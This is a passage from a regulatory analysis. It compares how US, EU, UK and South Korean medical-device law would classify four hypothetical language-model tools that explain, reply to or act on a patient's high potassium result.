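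The other, smaller change concerns the FDA's rule on time-critical decisions. In 2022 the agency applied this rule under the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer does so, but still considers time-criticality under the fourth. The 29 January reissue deleted leftover references to the old position. Time-critical software is still a device, and because it fails the fourth criterion, the new discretion does not cover it.

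The policy gives no general test for when only one option is appropriate. For diagnoses, the FDA's example refers to cases where the alternatives are "highly improbable". In practice the maker decides, often without the FDA seeing the product. The fact that a language model confidently offers one answer does not mean that only one is appropriate. Enforcement discretion also protects makers less than an exclusion does, because guidance does not bind the FDA and the agency can change its policy without new legislation.

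In one of the new examples, which is close to patient communication, software analyses a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary for the patient's radiology or pathology report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation from clinical guidelines. A professional should then review, revise and finalise the draft. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this function, but it would focus its oversight on the software if the software analysed the image itself. This enforcement discretion also ends if the diagnostic recommendation relies on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

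The condition about sources could matter a great deal for language models. A tool that retrieves a named guideline and applies it to the findings can probably meet the condition, but one that writes the recommendation from what the model learned in training probably cannot, even if the text is identical.

### Discretion for low-risk patient tools

Under a separate, older policy on device software functions, dated 2022, the FDA generally exercises enforcement discretion for software that helps patients manage a disease without giving specific treatment suggestions. According to the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the agency does not expect makers of such software to submit it for review, or to register and list it.

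The policy covers more than reminders and diet coaching. It includes software that:

- uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional;
- uses a questionnaire about symptoms to recommend the most appropriate type of health care facility;
- reports drug interactions to patients, taking account of their diagnosis and current medicines.

These examples are close to version C. A questionnaire that sends someone to an emergency department gives the patient advice about urgency without a clinician's review. But under the same policy, the FDA actively oversees software that analyses a patient's own data and gives that patient a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation. It also oversees software that analyses readings from a blood glucose monitor and alerts the user when they are out of range. Version C combines a symptom questionnaire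 with a laboratory value, and the FDA has given no example that combines the two.

The policy dates from 2013. The FDA described its 2022 revision as minor and still lists that text as final. A reviewer can read all the questions and branches in a conventional symptom checker, but a language model can hold a conversation on the same subject with no fixed set of branches. The assumption that such tools pose a low risk therefore comes from software that was much easier to inspect.

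The policy also leaves a gap for licensed practitioners, whom the FDA does not treat as manufacturers if they build software solely for their own professional practice and do not promote it for others to use. In the FDA's example, a doctor creates an app that records patients' heart rhythms, and colleagues in the same group practice or telehealth network may give it to their patients too. A group practice could presumably build version C on a general-purpose model under the same rule. Its patients would face the same errors as customers of a company selling version C, but the practice would not need clearance as a manufacturer.

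### The 2026 wellness guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its policy on wellness products. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the statutory exclusion already covers wellness software unrelated to disease, while the FDA's enforcement discretion covers products other than software. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the main change is that the policy now expressly includes wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin.

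The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) allows two kinds of claim. A product may promote general health without mentioning any disease. It may also link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease, if the link is well accepted and the maker claims only that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. In both cases the product must pose a low risk. The FDA warns that a product covered by the policy has not thereby been shown to be safe or effective.

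Version A does not qualify, because it explains a clinical test to people under treatment. However, one of the FDA's examples covers a similar subject. A wearable for elite athletes may monitor lactate, haemoglobin and electrolyte balance, which includes potassium, provided the maker has validated the values and labels the product for exercise and fitness only.

When a reading is outside the range for wellness use, such a product may also tell its user that seeing a health professional could be helpful. The notice must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or include a clinical threshold. These conditions keep wellness products from making diagnoses, but they also encourage vague messages. The notice may read "You may wish to speak to a professional" but not "this reading is abnormal and you should call today", although the second message would be much better for a person with dangerously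 high potassium.

### Products that mix device and non-device functions

A company could sell versions A and C in one app. Section 520(o)(2) covers such products, and the FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) explains how the agency applies it. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Multifunctional Devices* (2020), the Cures Act bars the FDA from directly regulating the non-device functions. Covington's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Multiple Function Digital Health Software* (2020) describes how the agency may still review those functions to assess their effect on the device function.

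In the combined app, a patient who reads in the explanation that 6.1 is "slightly above average" may never open the part that would have told them to go to hospital. The FDA could take that into account when reviewing version C, even if it could not review version A by itself.

The policy works best when the functions are separate, such as one screen that stores readings and another that calculates a dose. A conversation lacks this separation, because a patient can ask what potassium is, then whether 6.1 is high, then whether to skip tonight's tablet, and one model answers all three in the same window. The maker can describe these as separate functions, but the description means little unless the software stops or changes its behaviour when the conversation turns to treatment.

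### California's disclosure rule

State law can cover tools and users that the FDA does not regulate. *California AB 3030* (2024) covers patient communication written by generative AI, which includes language models. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to BCLP's *California Turns to the Use of AI in Healthcare*.

California's law applies to health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices. If they use generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human (text quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Audio messages must give the disclaimer at the start and end, and videos must display it throughout, according to Inside Privacy's *California Enacts Health AI Bill and Protections for Neural Data*. ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers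 for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* notes that the law does not cover messages about scheduling and billing.

AB 3030 exempts messages that a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed, so a patient who receives one has no right under the law to know that AI drafted it. In August 2024, before AB 3030 became law, the Medical Board of California (2024) listed the exemption for written messages among the bill's recent amendments.

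AB 3030's duties apply only to health care providers, so a company that sells version A directly to patients has no duties under this law. A clinic that sends version A's explanations to its own patients must add the disclaimer and contact details, as must a group practice that built its own tool. Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* notes that AB 3030 lists no specific penalties and relies on the disciplinary procedures that already apply to each kind of provider, such as action by the state medical board.

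For patient communication, AB 3030 requires a disclaimer and contact instructions, but it doesn't require clinics to show that an explanation is safe, accurate or understood by patients. The contact instructions are probably more useful than the disclaimer because they give a worried patient something to do. The disclaimer may make some readers more careful, but it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong. Neither helps a patient who sees no reason to call after reading a mistakenly reassuring explanation of a potassium level of 6.1.

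### The four potassium products under US law

| Version | Likely status | Evidence before sale | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewrites the report | Not a device if it only displays the result and gives general background; probably a device if it interprets the result for the patient | None for the FDA in the first case; in the second, none if discretion applies, otherwise a premarket submission | How much rewording counts as interpretation |
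| B: drafts a reply | Outside device law or under discretion for routine results; probably a device for urgent ones | No submission for routine results, but validation findings that the clinician can review | Whether a draft to a patient is a recommendation to the clinician who edits it |
| C: advises on emergency care | A device | None if the discretion for symptom questionnaires applies; otherwise a premarket submission, probably with clinical data | Whether using a laboratory result removes the discretion |
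| D: changes the dose | A device | A premarket submission, probably with clinical data | Whether a suitable predicate exists |

If version A does need a submission, it might go through De Novo classification, as 23andMe's genetic test did. The most useful evidence would be software verification and human factors testing. The maker can avoid all of this by limiting the tool to display and education. For that limit to be credible, the maker would have to stop the model from answering a patient's follow-up questions about their own risk, since the FDA can treat the product's design as evidence of its intended use.

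Version B has the strongest support in the 2026 guidance because, as with the drafted radiology summary, software writes the text and a professional revises and finalises it. The FDA appears to regard the professional as the person receiving the recommendation, even when the text will go to a patient. But a reply about a potassium of 6.1 may be time-critical, in which case version B fails the fourth criterion and loses the benefit of the new discretion. Its maker could send dangerous results straight to a clinician without a draft, which would improve the product's legal position and probably be safer.

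The amount of evidence the law requires for version C could depend on which inputs the maker chooses. There is a good case for enforcement discretion if the tool only asks about weakness and palpitations. If it also reads the potassium result and medication list, it looks more like patient-specific analysis, which the FDA oversees. Adding this data would almost certainly improve the advice, since nobody can judge the urgency of a potassium problem from symptoms alone, but it would also make a submission more likely to be needed. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper does not change these rules.

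No exclusion plausibly covers Version D. The FDA's closest example is a calculator for a diabetic patient's insulin dose. It fails the third criterion because its user is not a health professional, and the fourth because the decision is time-critical. Version D goes further by changing the dose itself. Its maker could use the 510(k) route if it found a suitable predicate, though the FDA would have good reason to ask for a clinical study.

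## How European Union law classifies the same tools

The European Union has no counterpart to the American list of excluded software functions, and no published policy of enforcement discretion like the FDA's. A company that wants to sell version A there has to work out whether the software is a medical device and, if so, its risk class. The class determines whether the company can declare for itself that the product meets the rules or needs an outside body to confirm it.

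The main guide to both questions is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), usually cited as MDCG 2019-11. The Group, which consists of representatives of the member states, first issued the guidance in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. The guidance does not bind the courts.

### Whether the software is a device

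The Group sets out five steps. First, the maker confirms that the product is software. Second, the maker checks whether it is an accessory to another device or controls one. The third step excludes software that does nothing with data beyond storage, archival, communication, simple search or lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that the original can be restored exactly. The fourth excludes software that does not act for the benefit of individual patients, such as a medical atlas or a generic treatment pathway. Fifth, the maker compares any remaining software with the legal definition of a device.

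That list includes "communication", but version A probably falls outside the term. A footnote defines it as the flow of information from a source to a receiver, and the Group's examples are email, paging, video calls and speech-to-text, all of which carry a message that somebody else composed, whereas version A composes a new one. The definition does not expressly require the message to arrive unaltered, though that is the natural reading. The Group also accepts compression only when nothing is lost, and a rewrite that drops the laboratory's warning flag loses information.

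Failing the third step does not by itself make Version A a device. Software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device if the change is made for a medical purpose, but changes made for appearance or compatibility normally don't count. Explaining a result is not among the Regulation's medical purposes, so a maker that promises only a more readable report can reasonably argue that its software is not a device. That argument probably fails if the maker promises that patients will know when to seek help.

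In a note on laboratory software, the Group says that software is not a diagnostic device if it only changes how an available result is presented, such as by converting units, plotting results over time or comparing a result with limits that the user has set. This further supports version A, which might be able to label a potassium of 6.1 "high" and stay outside device law. The FDA, by contrast, treats flagging an out-of-range value as analysis.

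The Group reasons that such results are "available, readable and understandable without the intervention of the software". That is true for a doctor reading 6.1 mmol/L, but much less so for version A's customers, who want the tool because they could not understand the report. The Group also says that threshold alerts in telemedicine may be devices if they have a medical purpose, so a maker should not rely too heavily on the laboratory note.

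The Group states that the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device. If version A's purpose is not medical, the device rules do not apply to it, even if it misleads many people.

Software can remain subject to device law even when a clinician reviews its output. The Group treats software as a device if it combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, whether the recommendation goes to a professional or to someone else. One of its examples is software that ranks chemotherapy options for people with a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of some cancers, and shows the list to a health professional. The Group puts that software in class IIa. In the United States, such software can fall outside device law.

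### Why blood results fall under a separate regulation

Software that works on blood results usually comes under a related law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which covers tests on samples taken from the body. If the software uses only data from such tests, that law applies. If it also uses data from ordinary medical devices, such as a scanner or a blood-pressure monitor, the maker must decide which source matters more to the software's intended purpose.

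Version A uses only the laboratory report, so if it is a device, it is a diagnostic one. Version C also uses symptoms and a medication list, but its output still depends mainly on the potassium result. Version D is harder to classify, because a decision about a blood-pressure medicine may depend as much on blood-pressure readings as on potassium.

EU law sorts diagnostic devices into classes A to D, which are unrelated to the letters of the four versions here. Software that no specific rule covers goes into class B. Class C includes tests that monitor substances in the body where a wrong result could lead to a life-threatening decision, and potassium tests fit this description fairly well. Software in class B or C needs outside assessment before sale.

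### Rule 11 and the nearly empty class I

Most other communication tools that count as devices, including those that explain scans, fall under the Medical Device Regulation. It has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and software is mainly the subject of Rule 11:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa.
- It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
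- Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

If more than one rule applies, the strictest wins.

The Group reads "all other software" as a small category. In its view, all medical device software provides information for medical decisions, so the first part of the rule applies to nearly everything. Its examples for class I are an app that estimates fertile days for people trying to conceive and an app that turns chosen symbols into speech for people who have difficulty talking. The second is literally a communication tool, but it conveys the user's own message without interpreting anything. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that Rule 11 has put most medical software in class IIa, including most apps that help patients manage their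 own conditions. The FDA generally leaves such apps alone if they give no specific treatment suggestions.

The Group also shows how the IMDRF's risk grid corresponds to the EU classes:

| IMDRF category | Class under Rule 11 |
|---|---|
| IV | III |
| III | IIb |
| II | IIa |
| I | IIa |

The mapping puts the higher IMDRF categories in separate EU classes but combines the lowest two. Tools that only inform are therefore in the same class whether they explain scans of sprained wrists or of suspected tumours. Restricting such a tool to minor conditions lowers its IMDRF category but not its EU class.

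Hauglid and Mahler (2023) argued in *Doctor Chatbot* that a chatbot delivering therapy for depression does not provide information for somebody's decision, because the conversation is itself the treatment. Rule 11 would then leave it in class I. The Group's guidance suggests a higher class. It puts therapy software in class III under Rule 22 if the software's own diagnostic function determines the follow-up treatment, and in class IIa if a specialist decides on the therapy from the software's output. Hauglid and Mahler doubted that Rule 22 applies, because it concerns devices that act on biological functions. If they are right, a chatbot that treats depression faces a less strict assessment than one that explains a scan.

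### What changes between class I and class IIa

The safety and performance requirements are the same in every class, but the class determines who checks that a device meets them. In class I the maker normally assesses its own product, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. From class IIa upwards the maker also needs a notified body, an organisation, often private, that a member state has authorised to assess devices. As Hauglid and Mahler explain, the notified body mainly reviews the maker's documentation.

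COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) adds that the class determines how often the notified body samples the technical documentation and how often the maker has to report to the authorities. COCIR is a trade association for makers of imaging equipment and health software.

Notified bodies have been in short supply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic devices. The industry has more than 38,000 companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. The Commission's evaluation found that the present rules had improved safety and transparency, but that compliance costs were often disproportionate. A start-up that can keep its explainer in class I, or outside device law, avoids both the wait for a notified body and its fee.

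### The duty to carry out a clinical evaluation

Article 61 of the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation for every device, including those in class I. The maker specifies how much clinical evidence it needs and justifies that level based on the device's characteristics and intended purpose. It then critically reviews the published literature and the available clinical investigations, and considers alternative treatments.

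The Group's separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, MDCG 2020-1, follows the three parts of the IMDRF scheme. The diagnostic regulation has an equivalent duty, called performance evaluation, which requires a clinical performance study unless the maker can justify relying on other clinical performance data.

Article 61(10) lets a maker go without clinical data where such data would not be an appropriate way to show that the device meets the requirements. The maker must justify this from its risk management, how the device interacts with the body, the intended clinical performance and the claims it makes for the device. The maker must also explain in the technical documentation why non-clinical tests are enough. The separate duty to carry out clinical investigations for class III and implantable devices still applies, with its own exceptions.

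The claims matter most for a communication tool. Suppose a company sells a program that explains scan reports and claims only that it preserves the radiologist's meaning. It might be adequate to compare several thousand original reports with their rewrites and test whether lay readers understand the rewrites. If the company also claims that its explanations get more patients to their follow-up appointments, laboratory tests can't establish that, so the company would need data from real patients or would have to drop the claim.

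The maker of a class I device must still keep a file that shows how the device meets the requirements, and a national authority can ask to see it. The Group says that clinical evidence must support every claim about a device's medical purpose, and that a maker without such evidence may neither apply the CE mark nor make the claim. However, nobody outside the company has to read a class I file before the first patient uses the device, so a careless maker may not discover that its evidence is inadequate until something goes wrong.

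### The proposed revision of Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of both regulations, which it expects to save more than €3 billion a year. Several changes would affect language-model tools. More kinds of data would count as clinical data, and more makers could rely on non-clinical evidence alone. Notified bodies would have a smaller role in assessing low- and medium-risk devices. A maker and its notified body could also agree in advance on changes the maker may make later, which would help a company whose model supplier issues frequent updates.

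The Commission also rewrote Rule 11. A Commission official said the aim was to match the class of software more closely to clinical risk and avoid placing it too high, according to RAPS. The proposed text, which COCIR quotes in full, begins by putting medical software in class I and then lists exceptions:

- Class III covers critical situations with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
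- Class IIb covers serious situations with a risk of causing serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, and software that drives clinical management in critical situations.
- Class IIa covers non-serious situations, software that drives clinical management in serious situations, and software that informs it in serious or critical ones.

Lawyers disagree about the effect. Gleiss Lutz, a German firm, reads the text as making class I the general rule. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. The second reading fits the text better, because if non-serious situations lead to class IIa, and serious and critical ones lead to class IIa or higher, it is hard to find a situation left for class I. COCIR makes the same objection. A wrist-scan explainer would stay in its current class, despite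 the Commission's stated aim.

COCIR also objects that makers could describe their software as "informing" clinical management when it really "drives" it, so the class would depend on the maker's choice of verb. It proposes asking whether a health professional oversees the output before anyone acts on it:

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
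| Professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

This test is easier to check than the difference between informing and driving. It also creates a real class I for minor conditions. But it could mean much stricter rules for tools that patients use alone. A tool that explains brain-scan reports in suspected stroke is probably in class IIa now. It could move to class III if patients read its explanations without supervision, but stay in class IIa if a radiologist checked each one first. COCIR's members sell largely to hospitals, where that supervision is easiest to arrange. The proposal assumes that the professional's review works, although COCIR says the review must be clinically meaningful and not merely formal.

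The European Parliament's public health committee has since adopted a position that keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported on 25 November 2026 that the full Parliament was due to vote in December. Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a final text, and the existing Rule 11 applies until they do.

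Improving Rule 11 would make little difference to a potassium tool, because the Commission has not proposed changing the classes for diagnostic devices.

### How device class triggers the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was adopted in 2024 and uses the device regulations to decide which medical AI is "high-risk". An AI system that is a medical device is high-risk if those regulations require a third party to assess it. This rule covers software in class IIa or above and diagnostic software in class B or above, but not class I software that the maker assesses itself.

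Makers of high-risk systems have further duties concerning risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some of these duties address problems typical of language models. But a company can avoid both these duties and the notified body with a single successful argument about its product's purpose, and critics argue that a general-purpose model has no definable purpose.

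Hauglid and Mahler, writing about the draft Act, noted that the main AI requirements might not apply to software that automatically writes entries in patients' records, because its status as a device is uncertain. Yet a mistake in a record can mislead the next doctor. Version B raises a similar problem when it drafts a reply that only restates a result.

The link between the two laws may not last, because the Commission's December 2025 proposal would also change how the AI Act lists the device regulations. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Act would then largely not apply to medical devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, criticised the parliamentary committee's position, warning that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies and would lose work, but the association is right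 that the two changes would remove safeguards at the same time.

Under the Act as adopted, high-risk duties apply to products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing this by up to a year. On either timetable, device makers do not yet have to meet these duties in December 2026.

### The four potassium products under EU law

| Version | Likely status | Outside review before sale | Main difference from US law |
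|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewrites the report | Not a device if it only presents the result more readably; diagnostic class B or C if it interprets the result for the patient | None in the first case; a notified body in the second | Marking a result "high" may be allowed, but an interpreting tool cannot rely on enforcement discretion |
| B: drafts a reply | Possibly not a device if the draft only restates the result; diagnostic class B or C if it recommends a next step | A notified body once the draft makes recommendations | Review by a clinician does not take the software outside device law |
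| C: advises on emergency care | A device, probably in diagnostic class C | A notified body | No discretion for symptom questionnaires |
| D: changes the dose | A device, in class III or diagnostic class C depending on which regulation applies | A notified body | No route based mainly on similarity to a predicate |

US and EU law differ most over version B. In the United States, a professional's review can keep routine drafts outside device law or under enforcement discretion. In the EU, the same review can help the maker show that it has controlled the risks, but software that drafts a recommendation to repeat the test or stop the ACE inhibitor is still a device. A notified body must certify it before the maker can sell it, even if a clinician reads every message.

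The EU rule for version C is also stricter and more predictable. An American maker has a legal reason to leave out the potassium result, but a European maker gains much less by doing so. Without the laboratory data, version C would probably move from the diagnostic regulation to Rule 11. That rule puts software that drives decisions in a critical situation in class IIb, so a notified body would still have to assess it.

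The choice of regulation could matter a great deal for version D, even though a wrong dose would put the patient in the same danger either way. The tool may be a class C diagnostic device if potassium is the decisive input, but it may be in class III, where the law generally requires a clinical investigation, if the decisive input is blood pressure.

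## How the United Kingdom and South Korea handle language-model tools

The EU's Rule 11 does not apply in Great Britain because the United Kingdom left the EU before the Medical Device Regulation took full effect. Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which take their risk classes from a 1993 European directive. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. A company may therefore need outside certification to sell a program in Northern Ireland that it can sell in Great Britain on its own declaration.

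In the United Kingdom, the National Health Service (NHS) can ask its suppliers for evidence that device law does not require. South Korea has a new law for digital medical products and a guideline specifically for generative AI.

### The class I route in Great Britain

The UK's 2002 Regulations define a medical device by its intended purpose, as EU law does. Regulators determine that purpose from the maker's labelling, instructions and promotional materials. The MHRA said in 2023 that medical language models are not exempt from these rules, even if compliance is difficult.

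Many people use chatbots that fall outside those rules. MHRA's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025) cites a survey in which just under one in ten people most often used language-model chatbots for information about health and care. Most of them presumably used general assistants.

Software that counts as a device is classified mainly under two rules. Rule 10 puts software that allows "direct diagnosis" in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 12 puts most other software in class I, making that class the default in Great Britain, whereas very little software falls into it in the EU. The maker of a class I device declares that the device meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. For class IIa and above, an Approved Body, the British counterpart of a notified body, must first review the clinical evidence,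 risk management and labelling.

The maker of version C has to decide whether advice to go to hospital amounts to a diagnosis. According to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), software allows direct diagnosis if it makes the diagnosis or provides decisive information for one, or if its maker claims it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. When the users are lay people, an indicative diagnosis may be enough. Telling a patient that a potassium of 6.1 is dangerously high probably meets this test and puts version C in class IIa. If the tool displays only "go to the emergency department today", the maker has a better argument for class I, although both messages send the patient to hospital.

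Version C might instead fall under the part of the 2002 Regulations that covers tests on blood and other samples. That part also lets makers self-declare most products, with exceptions such as home tests.

Makers of Class I devices still need clinical evidence and have duties after sale. Since June 2025, every device maker in Great Britain has had to run a system for monitoring its products in use, report serious incidents to the MHRA and investigate them. Makers of products that are not devices have none of these duties, so whether a tool legally counts as a device matters even if no outside body would have reviewed it.

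### Transcripts and summaries of consultations

The MHRA has defined that boundary in most detail for ambient scribes, which record a consultation and write it up. In 2025 NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, published guidance that distinguished plain transcription from generated summaries. According to Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, a tool could count as a "high functionality medical device" if it used generative AI for further processing, such as summarising.

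This distinction makes sense because anyone with the recording can check a transcript word for word, whereas a summary leaves out most of the conversation, and the model selects what to keep. If a patient says they stopped a blood-pressure medicine and the summary omits it, the next doctor may adjust the wrong dose.

In October 2025, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) required suppliers to have class I device registration to be listed.

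The MHRA's guidance of 29 July 2026 treats scribes as administrative tools, not devices, if they only transcribe or summarise a consultation, suggest clinical codes for conditions mentioned in it, or draft a letter from existing information. A clinician must also review the output, and the maker must not intend the tool to add clinical suggestions. A scribe becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself.

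The MHRA also says that the technology a product uses does not determine its purpose, so a scribe is no longer a device just because it uses generative AI to summarise. However, the maker's claims can make a product a device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a plain summarising tool becomes a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". In another, a scribe with an optional "insights" feature that proposes diagnoses falls under device law despite its maker's disclaimers.

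The MHRA accepts that a language model may produce output beyond its stated purpose, and says that this does not in itself give the product a new purpose. It expects makers to prevent such output through design before they rely on warnings. A product that is not legally a device could therefore produce a summary containing an invented diagnosis, although its maker would have failed to meet the MHRA's expectations.

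In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objects that summarising tools judge what is relevant, which can influence care. It also warns that regulators could treat similar technologies differently because of their marketing, and the MHRA's own example of the advertised summariser confirms this. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), by contrast, the trade association techUK welcomed the guidance for its clarity.

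Makers of class I devices assess their own products, so the change removed less scrutiny before sale than the College's criticism might suggest. The greater loss is the legal duty to monitor a summarising tool and report serious incidents. The College expects that individual clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors.

Under the MHRA's guidance, version B is probably not a medical device as long as the draft only restates what is already in the record. If the tool adds its own recommendation to repeat the potassium test, it probably becomes a device, even though a clinician edits the reply.

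### What NHS buyers must ask for

NHS safety standards apply to digital products whether or not they are medical devices. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, a buyer should obtain the supplier's clinical safety case, required by the standard DCB0129. The buyer must then complete its own safety case and hazard log under a companion standard, DCB0160. It also needs a data protection assessment. Suppliers on the registry must pass the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a general NHS checklist.

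Other requirements deal more directly with how well the tool works:

- Buyers should ask how often the tool makes errors or leaves things out, with validation by the kinds of clinicians who will use it.
- Suppliers on the registry must provide evidence of real-world benefit in the NHS setting where they propose to sell.
- Suppliers must add safeguards that keep the output within the intended use.
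- Buyers should confirm that the tool works for people with different accents.
- Buyers should collect and analyse their own monitoring data, separately from the maker's.

Hospitals may run pilots for up to four months, but suppliers must still follow the rules during a pilot. In their joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA also ask boards to secure contractual rights to deal with changes in performance, including when the supplier updates its model.

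Some of these requirements are more demanding than a class I declaration, in which a company could declare its own device compliant without showing a hospital its omission rate. But suppliers certify themselves for the registry, and NHS England checks only that the submissions are complete. NHS England also tells buyers to define their own measures of accuracy, so one hospital might reject an error rate that another accepts.

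NHS England wrote the scribing guidance for tools that a health organisation chooses and staff supervise. If a company sells version A directly to patients, there is no NHS buyer to ask the company for a safety case.

### The NICE tiers

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth using. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (NICE, 2024) sets out the evidence that products should provide to show their value to the British health and care system. The accompanying user guide (NICE, 2023) is mainly for people who decide what to buy. The framework is not a licence, and a product can be sold legally without meeting it.

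The framework has three tiers:

| Tier | Products | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Those that save money or staff time without directly affecting patients' health | General standards for safety, data and design, and signs that the benefits appear in practice |
| B | Those for communicating about health and care, keeping health diaries or promoting good health | The same, plus reliable health information where the product provides it |
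| C | Those that inform or drive clinical management, diagnose or treat | The same, plus studies of how well the product works |

The framework puts "communicating about health and care" one tier below tools that only inform a clinical decision. This comes closer than any of the device laws to giving communication tools their own category. However, the equivalent category in the 2018 version covered two-way communication, such as video consultations, and that definition is too narrow for version A. A strict evaluator might therefore put version A in tier C if its explanation affects what a patient does about the result.

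The 2018 version also had a much wider range of requirements. Covington's *NICE adopts evidence standards for the development and assessment of digital health* (2018) reported that the minimum evidence for the lowest tier could be a plausible way of working that people in the field considered useful. Best practice for the highest tier was one or more high-quality randomised trials in a setting relevant to Britain. Those tiers no longer apply. NICE began a wider update in June 2021, partly to align the framework with new regulation and cover algorithms that keep changing. The framework appears to be current, since NICE's *Digital health* page still directed developers to it in May 2026.

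### The National Commission and the reforms of 2026

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 61% considered the requirements for clinical evidence insufficient. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a call, so these figures don't measure opinion across the health service.

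The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It found that many makers of AI products declare them as class I themselves, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. It also found that some of these products may need more oversight before use. The Commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device and adopting a classification system that addresses the known limitations of self-declared class I.

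The Commission also proposed staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as evidence accumulated. The maker of version C might first supply it to a few hospitals, where staff would check its advice on each potassium result, and later apply to offer it directly to patients. The Commission's other recommendations include continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information on each device, and fines for makers that break the rules.

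The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The same day, the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). Accepting the recommendations commits the government to a direction but does not itself change the law. The stricter monitoring duties of June 2025 are already in force, while the new definition and classes are still plans.

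The Commission's proposals are also in tension with the MHRA's July guidance. The Commission was concerned that regulators get too little information about class I devices, but six weeks earlier the MHRA had confirmed that many summarising tools did not need to be in class I. A wider definition of a device could bring some of these tools back into class I.

### South Korea's guideline on generative AI

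South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act took effect on 24 January 2025. The government issued a guideline that day on reviewing and approving generative AI medical devices, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2025). BioWorld's *South Korea issues world’s first generative AI medical device guideline* calls it the first of its kind.

The guideline gives examples of generative AI products that are devices and explains how to prepare an application. It therefore helps the maker of version C more than the maker of version A, who must first find out whether to apply. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025) gives a rough test, which is that AI that provides clinical decision support is typically a "digital medical device" and needs approval from the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS). The product's medical function brings it under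 the law, while its use of generative AI affects how the company applies.

The ministry also accepts more kinds of evidence for digital products than it did before. Its presentation to the IMDRF, MFDS (2025), lists real-world evidence and performance evaluations of a product's components among the acceptable health data. For version C, a company might test separately how accurately the tool reads the potassium result and how well it judges urgency. These tests can locate a fault, but they would not show whether patients understand the final advice and go to hospital. The ministry also expects makers to manage cybersecurity throughout a product's life.

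In November 2025 the ministry added two guidelines to the one from January. One covers labelling, and the other gives detailed rules for deciding whether a product is a digital medical device and how to classify and grade it, according to MLex's *South Korea issues more guidelines on AI-applied medical products* (2025). The maker of version A would need to start with the second guideline.

### Versions A and C compared

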